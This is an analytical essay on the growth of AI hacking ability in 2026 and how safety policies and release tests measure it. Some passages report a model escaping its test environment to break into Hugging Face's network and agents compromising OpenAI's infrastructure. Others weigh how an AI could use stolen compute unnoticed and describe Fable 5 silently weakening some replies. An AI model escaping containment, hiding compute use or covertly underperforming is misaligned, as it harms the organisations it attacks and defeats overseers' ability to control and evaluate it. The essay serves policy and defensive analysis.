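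In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose well above AISI's trend, and the tasks became too easy to measure how far above it they were. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit. On "The Last Ones", a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version had failed there, so hacking ability can rise noticeably between versions of a single model.

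Epoch AI reached a more cautious conclusion in June. Its index combines about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The jump in exploitation ability therefore looks real, though its size is uncertain.

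Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws than earlier models. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for such a large search. The same doubt applies to the 75 bugs that the security company Palo Alto Networks found with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. Early users couldn't leave all the work to the models, as the title of Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) indicates.

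curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a useful comparison because its developers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and reported four more that were false alarms. Epoch AI infers that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantages were mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. One heavily checked program is thin evidence, but it fits the view that part of the spring surge came from more searching.

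Later models have gone further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test on which Mythos Preview stood out in June.

AISI also built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a research company with much stronger protection and contains no planted route for an attacker. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show what the models can do without them, which may be more than public users can get them to do.

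Sol's failure illustrates the bottom row of the table of attempts. If its chance of success was zero, no amount of work on its own software would have helped. A few failures can't show that the chance was zero, because a model with a 5 percent chance per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time. Even so, a 44 percent increase in attempts is far too small to explain a change from no successes to success on every attempt.

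Better models can also make success cheaper. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median cost of a run fell from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, or by 61 percent. The median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. Sol's work on its kernels and draft model might have saved 30 percent of the cost, about half as much.

### Did self-improvement cause any of this?

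Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, describes recent cyber threats as a hint of recursive self-improvement. Scribner also cites an OpenAI employee who said the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, with people directing the experiments. Training is being automated and AI models are getting better at hacking, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

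The faster trend probably began too early for self-improvement to be its main cause. AISI measures that trend from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. At that time, Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, and agents could do little research without close supervision. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning better explain the first year of faster growth.

Self-improvement is a more plausible cause of the jump in spring 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025. By April, six months at that rate would bring 11.4 months of progress at the earlier pace, putting a new model 5.4 months ahead of the old trend. METR estimates that AI assistance currently causes 80 percent of the acceleration. If that share applied to the whole period, AI assistance accounts for about 4.3 of the 5.4 months, which is within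 Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview.

This match shows only that the explanation is possible. It depends on hacking ability improving in step with general ability, and on applying METR's 80 percent to a period in which METR thinks other causes also contributed. Mythos Preview may simply have been an unusually large step up, as some analysts of METR's data have suggested. The interval is also so wide that AI assistance could account for most of the jump or a minor part of it.

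The horizon trends almost certainly don't reflect cost gains from self-improvement, because AISI gives every model the same number of tokens, whatever those tokens cost. If better software gives a developer 44 percent more output per dollar, the model's score with 2.5 million tokens stays the same. Hacking ability per dollar may therefore have grown faster than the published trends show.

To test whether AI agents' research improves a model's hacking ability, a developer would have to record which changes to the model's training came from agents. It could then train two small models with the same compute, one with those changes and one without, and compare their hacking ability. A difference would show that the agents' research had an effect, although small models may be too weak at hacking to reveal one. The developer would also need to report how many security tasks it used in training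 and who made them. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a model got better at hacking because it got better at programming or because the developer trained it on security tasks.

Testers could provide the missing information about cost by publishing success rates for a fixed sum of money as well as for a fixed number of tokens. The difference between the two trends would show how much of the growth in ability comes from cheaper inference. Testers would still have to separate the effect of better software from the effects of cheaper chips and of price cuts that a developer makes to win customers.

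### Exercises and real targets

All three mechanisms work best when an agent can check its own results, and hacking exercises are designed to allow this. In many of them, the agent knows that a solution exists and gets a clear signal when it finds one. It can make mistakes without alerting anyone, and the testers can reset the system for the next attempt. A company's live network has none of these features. If progress in hacking comes mainly from quick feedback, exercise scores could rise much faster than the ability to attack real organisations.

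Part of the objection fails because the software on a real network is often available to anyone. An agent can study a copy of a browser or an operating system as freely as it studies an exercise, and the checks for memory errors work just as well there. Mythos Preview found flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, real programs that people had been testing for decades.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides stronger evidence. Its FrontierCyber test uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws and has a goal that testers can verify.

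| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 34 solved | 86 solved |

GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used database, a browser component and a mobile device, so the gains extend beyond artificial puzzles. But it still failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

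Zero Energy supports the same interpretation. The models had to form and test hypotheses, repair their own tools and combine what they learned from several systems, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. However, the network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range did not include cloud services, which most real organisations rely on.

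The lack of human defenders matters because a real attacker usually has to avoid notice. On Irregular's smaller exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent in both simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, up from 94 and 85 percent for Sol. It scored 52 percent in evasion, compared with Sol's 51. If that result holds more widely, evasion, the skill that matters most against an alert defender, is improving much more slowly than the others. Evasion also seems hard to train with real feedback, since an attacker may not learn what gave the attack away, or even that anyone noticed.

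Many real targets have weaknesses that take little skill to exploit. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of AISI's research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A model can break into a badly protected network without the skill that Zero Energy requires, and cheaper inference would let it examine more such networks.

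According to Martin, attacks had not risen to match by September, although software makers were issuing patches at record rates. Restricted access and safeguards may have held attacks back, criminals may need time to adopt the new tools, or exercises may overstate what models can do to real organisations. The objection that real targets are harder to check is weak for flaws in software that anyone can copy and test, but much stronger for attacks on live networks with people watching, where nobody has published comparable measurements.

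### Hacking as a source of compute

Hacking ability could also speed up self-improvement by letting an AI system use compute that nobody had granted it. The summer's incidents show that models can reach systems outside a test, and OpenAI found in July that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. But getting in is only a small part of the task. The system would also have to run useful experiments on the chips without anyone noticing, and a serious training run needs thousands of chips for weeks. A smaller amount of stolen compute would be easier to hide and could be used for more inference, but it would help much less in producing a better model.

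## What faster growth means for defence and for safety tests

Organisations have to prepare for the hacking tools that will exist when their preparations are finished, so the speed of AI progress matters as well as what models can do now. Suppose a company needs six months to replace its most exposed systems. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models can complete doubles every 8 months. At that rate, the length would grow 1.7-fold during the work (2^(6/8)). At AISI's later figure of 4.7 months per doubling, it would grow 2.4-fold.

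### Which parts of a repair speed up

AI has made finding flaws much faster and can help write patches, but other steps in a repair remain slow. Maintainers, the people responsible for a piece of software, still have to spend time confirming that a flaw is real, and there are often few of them. Organisations also have to find a suitable time to restart their machines to install a patch, and a better model does little to change that.

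Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the program before and after the change, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Suppose users take up to 30 days to install a patch and an attacker needs 20 days to turn it into an exploit. The last users to update are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to 2 days, those users are exposed for 28 days, even though they update no later than before. To get back to 10 days of exposure, everyone would have to install the patch within 12 days.

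Exploit-writing has become much easier to automate. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built 8 working exploits without help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These attacks gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

A model that anyone can download can do some of this too. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its source code before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Each exploit would need only one click from the victim.

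### The vulnerability figures for 2026

The number of known flaws has grown faster than forecasters expected. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 flaws for 2026, 46 percent above the original forecast. By mid-November the count had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

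Each of these records, called CVEs, describes a reported flaw, so a higher count partly reflects better searching by defenders. Attacks are a better measure of harm, and they grew much less in the first half of the year. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in that period, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. VulnCheck (2026) also counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as the 194 and 196 in the two previous years.

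Exploitation may have sped up in the second half of the year. The share of flaws exploited was still near 1.4 percent in November, but 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400. If that share applies to the whole year so far, attackers began exploiting about 900 flaws between July and mid-November, or 200 a month, compared with about 80 a month in the first half. The 1.4 percent and the 100,000 are both rounded, so the true increase could be smaller.

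VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, about the same share as for flaws in general. This is some evidence that flaws found with AI aren't unusually useful to attackers. It doesn't show how many attackers use AI themselves, because the label records who reported the flaw.

### Reported but not fixed

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models shows where repairs are delayed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that only 2,736 of the company's 26,153 findings had reached the ledger by early September. Of these, maintainers had fixed 202 and had received another 2,096 without a confirmed fix. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and had yet to report most of the rest. The company says that the pace depends on independent human review.

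A later VulnCheck review counted 4,866 reports without a confirmed fix and 217 fixes by November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In about two months, the number of reports without a confirmed fix rose by 2,770 and the number of fixes rose by 15.

The ledger probably undercounts the patched flaws. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, twice as many as the ledger, which the company had updated only in occasional batches. But even 421 is less than a fifth of the flaws reported by then.

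Some of the backlog may also be less serious than Anthropic's ratings indicate. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The experts in Anthropic's earlier check agreed with Claude far more often. Inflated ratings waste time because a maintainer with a hundred reports can't tell which to read first.

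Delay creates other problems. Maintainers or other researchers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so the work of confirming those was wasted. Security researchers also commonly set a deadline for publishing their findings. In June, VulnCheck counted 168 findings that were about to reach a 90-day deadline. If a researcher publishes on schedule before the maintainer has finished the patch, attackers can read about the flaw while users are still exposed to it.

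### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

Defenders have two advantages that attackers can't easily copy. The companies that develop the strongest models can give defenders access first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. The owners of a program can also change its code to fix a flaw, which permanently stops attackers from using that flaw on any machine that installs the patch.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is the best example of faster patching. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Anthropic reported in its first account of Glasswing that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and The Next Web reported that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches.

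If defenders are removing old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, defence should get easier with time. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, which suggests that well-searched software can have few flaws left that current models can find. A stronger model may still find more, and AI now writes a lot of new code that someone will have to search.

Attackers have less to do than defenders. They need only one flaw that works on one target, and they don't have to check that their exploit breaks nothing else. They can also use open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to help with hacking. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that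 AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities out of the wrong hands, and agreed.

There are also signs of real attacks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July incident in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of another company, Hugging Face. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and argues for more spending on them, so its conclusions deserve some caution.

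A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". That month Nathan Lambert, who had previously been less worried about open models, returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He guesses that defenders are putting far more people and money into patching, and he reads reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. A successful search for flaws would produce a surge of disclosures, and also a surge of work for everyone who has to install the patches.

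The defenders' case is strong for programs like Firefox, where one company owns the code, pays people to repair it and can update most users automatically. It is much weaker for a volunteer project with two maintainers, or for a hospital whose scanners run on software that nobody has updated in years. Faster progress makes this difference larger, because the company finds and fixes more flaws each month, while the hospital faces attackers whose tools have improved more since its last update.

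### The head start over open-weight models

Restricted access helps defenders only until attackers can download an equally capable model. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated this head start at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. They compared GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, with earlier closed models. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, used the institute's own tests and put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

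Open-weight models seem to be unusually far behind in hacking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lagged by 93 days in general ability. That model has since narrowed the cyber gap a little or at least kept it from growing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June.

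If progress doubles in speed, the same lag in months covers twice as much progress. If the best open-weight model lags the best closed one by 6.5 months, and the time horizon on hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, the closed model can handle tasks 2.6 times as long (2^(6.5/4.7)). If the time horizon doubles every 2.35 months, the ratio is 6.8.

A wider gap in capability helps defenders with early access because they can find flaws that nobody with an open-weight model could find. But they still have only 6.5 months to repair them, and the freely available models now improve twice as fast, so defenders have to keep up with about twice as much progress in that time. If installing the repairs takes as long as before, some of that work won't be finished.

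The lag might not stay the same in months, either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives its May estimate of the general lag as both four months and 8 points on the capabilities index. The gap in points might be what stays fixed, for example because open-weight developers can reproduce a given amount of progress once they have seen that it is possible. In that case, if the leaders move twice as fast and the followers keep up, the lag shrinks from four months to two. Nobody knows whether the lag will stay fixed in months or in points, which matters a great deal to anyone planning repairs around it.

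A developer of open-weight models can give defenders a short head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing the weights. That is long enough to find many flaws, but too short for most organisations to install the patches.

### What a test at release misses

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The test uses one set of weights, one scaffold and one token budget. After release, the weights may stay the same for months, but the developer and its users keep improving scaffolds, and better serving software makes larger token budgets affordable. Either change can take effect without the announcement of a new model.

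This has already made a difference in security work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its results to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them, running them at scale and filtering out their false reports. Booz Allen likewise concludes that testing a model alone understates the risk, and treats the model, scaffold, tools and degree of autonomy as one system.

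For an example, suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model completes 50 percent of a set of simulated attacks, and a new model completes 42 percent. The developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. In one of AISI's examples, each doubling of the token budget added about 5.4 percentage points. If the same rule applies here, a model that is d points below the threshold will reach it when output per dollar has grown by a factor of

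2^(d/5.4).

With d = 8, this factor is 2.8. Sol's work on its own software raised output per dollar by an estimated 1.44 times, which would add 2.8 points and bring the score to about 45 percent, still below the threshold. Suppose an agent then writes a better scaffold that adds 6 points. The scaffold alone would leave the model 2 points short of the threshold, and a saving the size of Sol's more than covers that gap. The model would then complete about 51 percent of the attacks for the same money, with the same weights that passed the test.

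The scaffold's 6 points are an assumption, but a modest one compared with what self-edited scaffolds have achieved on programming tests. A careful tester would also have used a good scaffold from the start, which leaves less room for later gains. However, the token budget in a test can be far below what a developer uses internally. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies apply roughly 10,000 times as much compute to their models as the public can. That is more than 13 doublings. The gain of 5.4 points per doubling can't continue that long, since no model can score above 100 percent, but a test at an ordinary budget is a poor guide to the developer's own agents.

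A developer can't repeat every test each time someone edits a prompt. It could instead decide in advance which changes call for a retest:

- Output per dollar has risen by enough to use up half of the model's distance from the threshold. For the model at 42 percent, half the distance is 4 points and the factor is about 1.7.
- A new scaffold raises the score on a small, fixed set of hacking tasks by more than the score normally varies between runs. The developer could run this set automatically whenever an agent changes the scaffold.
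- More people can use the model, or use it with fewer restrictions, for instance after a price cut or the removal of a safeguard.
- A set period has passed, such as three months. The period should get shorter if progress speeds up.

Running the tests would be cheap for a large developer. At the median costs reported for AISI's hardest range in December, ten runs would cost about $1,700 to $4,300. Staff time and designing tests that the latest models can't already pass would cost much more.

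Safeguards also need checking after release. According to a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in a classifier, a program that screens a model's use for danger, went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks, but a developer could just as easily overlook one in its cyber safeguards.

Retesting offers little protection for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Outsiders can improve the scaffold and even the weights for years afterwards. The test before release therefore has to leave a wider margin below the threshold. Z.ai's two weeks of evaluation could not replace that margin.

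### How the two safety policies treat cyber and self-improvement

OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies that tie safeguards to abilities, but they divide the risks differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as separate categories. In the April 2025 version, each has a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires them during development. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a report every few months. The August 2026 edition covers four threat models: serious misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk.

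| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | A category with High and Critical levels | Outside the four threat models, but subject to access limits and safeguards |
| AI self-improvement | High: like a capable mid-career research engineer. Critical, in the 2025 version: a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Overall progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI |

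The thresholds for self-improvement measure different things. OpenAI's High level describes what a model can do, so a test can in principle show before release whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's threshold describes how fast the company is progressing, which depends on all its models, engineers and chips. The company can only forecast that pace or estimate it afterwards. Anthropic's threshold is double the old pace, so it is easier to reach than the other speed threshold, which is five times the old pace.

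Anthropic treats cyber risk less formally, but it still limits access to risky capabilities. It restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and it gave Claude Fable 5, a general-use model released in June, safeguards that pass risky cyber requests to a weaker model. OpenAI has treated models as High in cyber capability since GPT-5.3-Codex.

Neither policy seems to consider the two abilities together. A model could be slightly below both the cyber threshold and the self-improvement threshold, and both assessments would allow it to go ahead with the lighter safeguards. But the self-improvement result affects how long the cyber result will remain true. If a developer's research doubles in speed, six months between cyber assessments cover a year of progress at the old rate. A simple rule would connect the two assessments by requiring a developer that reaches its self-improvement threshold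 to halve the time between cyber tests and double the margin it leaves below the cyber threshold.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic changed its self-improvement threshold in July 2026. As Cotra summarises it, the new threshold is met only if the company observes or expects that overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than from extra compute or other inputs.

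Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) applied this threshold to the models that existed on 15 July. The public version put the speed-up from AI below that factor of two and rated the risk from automated research as low. The commentary for security specialists described that rating as less confident than the one in the previous report, because models had reached the top scores on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless welcomed the document in *Anthropic Risk Report* for disclosing problems the company could have kept quiet.

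METR reviewed the report as part of its larger study of Anthropic, in which it judged that the company's progress had about doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. The private version of the report came close to saying so, stating that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* recounts. METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

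All of these estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference matters only because the policy attaches consequences to a single number. If developers had to report a best estimate and a range, they would have less reason to argue about which side of the threshold they are on.

The review came out on 5 November. That week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because expecting the speed-up is enough to meet the threshold.

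Almost four months passed between the date the August report covered and the announcement. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in nearly eight months. Outsiders could not have shortened the delay on their own, because they needed Anthropic's data to see the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

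### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had tried earlier in the year to stop others from using its models for this kind of research. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it announced limits on requests to help develop frontier language models in the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The limits covered training pipelines, the systems that spread training across many chips, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic's reason, quoted in Willison (2026), was that recent models had become able to speed up their own development.

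The limits were unusual because users couldn't see them. Risky cyber requests went to a weaker model, but requests about training stayed with Fable 5, which gave less effective help. Anthropic could weaken this help by changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activations, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

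Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down other people's research. A user whose experiment failed could not have known whether the idea or the model's help was at fault. An outside safety evaluator measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research could likewise have mistaken a deliberately weakened result for the model's true ability, and concluded that the model was further from a threshold than it was.

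The AI researcher Jeremy Howard also objected to the policy, saying that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else. The frontier would keep advancing, and Anthropic would gain power over the rest. If the aim is to slow self-improvement, he argued, the leading company should be barred from using its best model for AI research, and everyone else should have access to it. Howard himself would rather open up the technology than slow it down.

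Willison noted in an update that Anthropic backed down after widespread anger among researchers. He doesn't say whether the company dropped the limits or only made them visible. Making them visible would resolve his objection and the problem for evaluators, but not Howard's complaint.

### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei has proposed requiring the leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he combined this wait with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause.

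The wait would delay the next model by less than its own length, because research would continue with the older models. Suppose the new model would make the team s times as fast. In a wait of W days, the team does work that would otherwise have taken W/s days, so it loses

W − W/s = W(1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model would let the team work a third faster, waiting 90 days to use it delays development by about 22 days. If it would double the team's speed, the delay is 45 days. The rule therefore slows development most when self-improvement is strongest, which is sensible. It also gives testers 90 days to examine the model before the team builds anything with it.

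Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that ask for them. His charge fits the plan's compulsory assessments and testing better than its wait. A company that already has a large safety staff can more easily afford assessments and testing, but a wait that applies equally to every frontier developer would hold back the leader at least as much as anyone else.

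Rivals outside the law's reach would be a more serious problem. Raschka calculates that the best open-weight model is only 93 days behind the leaders in general ability. If each new generation delayed the leaders by 22 to 45 days, and developers elsewhere kept their present pace, the leaders would lose that lead after two to four generations. Closed models have a longer lead in cyber capability, but defenders rely on that lead to repair flaws. The loss may be smaller if much of the followers' progress comes from studying the leaders, because the followers would then slow down too.

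The wait would also do little for defenders who can't use the model. This supports Patel's demand that a company put its model into public use before building on it, and Howard's view that the leader should be the last to benefit. But public release would give attackers access at the same time, so for a model with strong hacking skills, it seems safer to give only defenders access for a period, as in Project Glasswing. The ledger suggests that 90 days would be enough to find thousands of flaws, but that fixing them would take much longer.

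The rule would apparently still let the new model work on its own serving software and scaffold, so by the end of the wait it might be considerably cheaper to run and better equipped than the version tested on the first day. The rule could also freeze the scaffold and token budget, or require a second test before the wait ends.

Someone would also have to decide when a model counts as "much stronger". Models have reached the maximum score on many of the tests a regulator might use, and METR's latest survey of the subject, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing several improvements in a row, each too small to trigger it. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare a new model with the last one that went through a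 wait, not just with its immediate predecessor.
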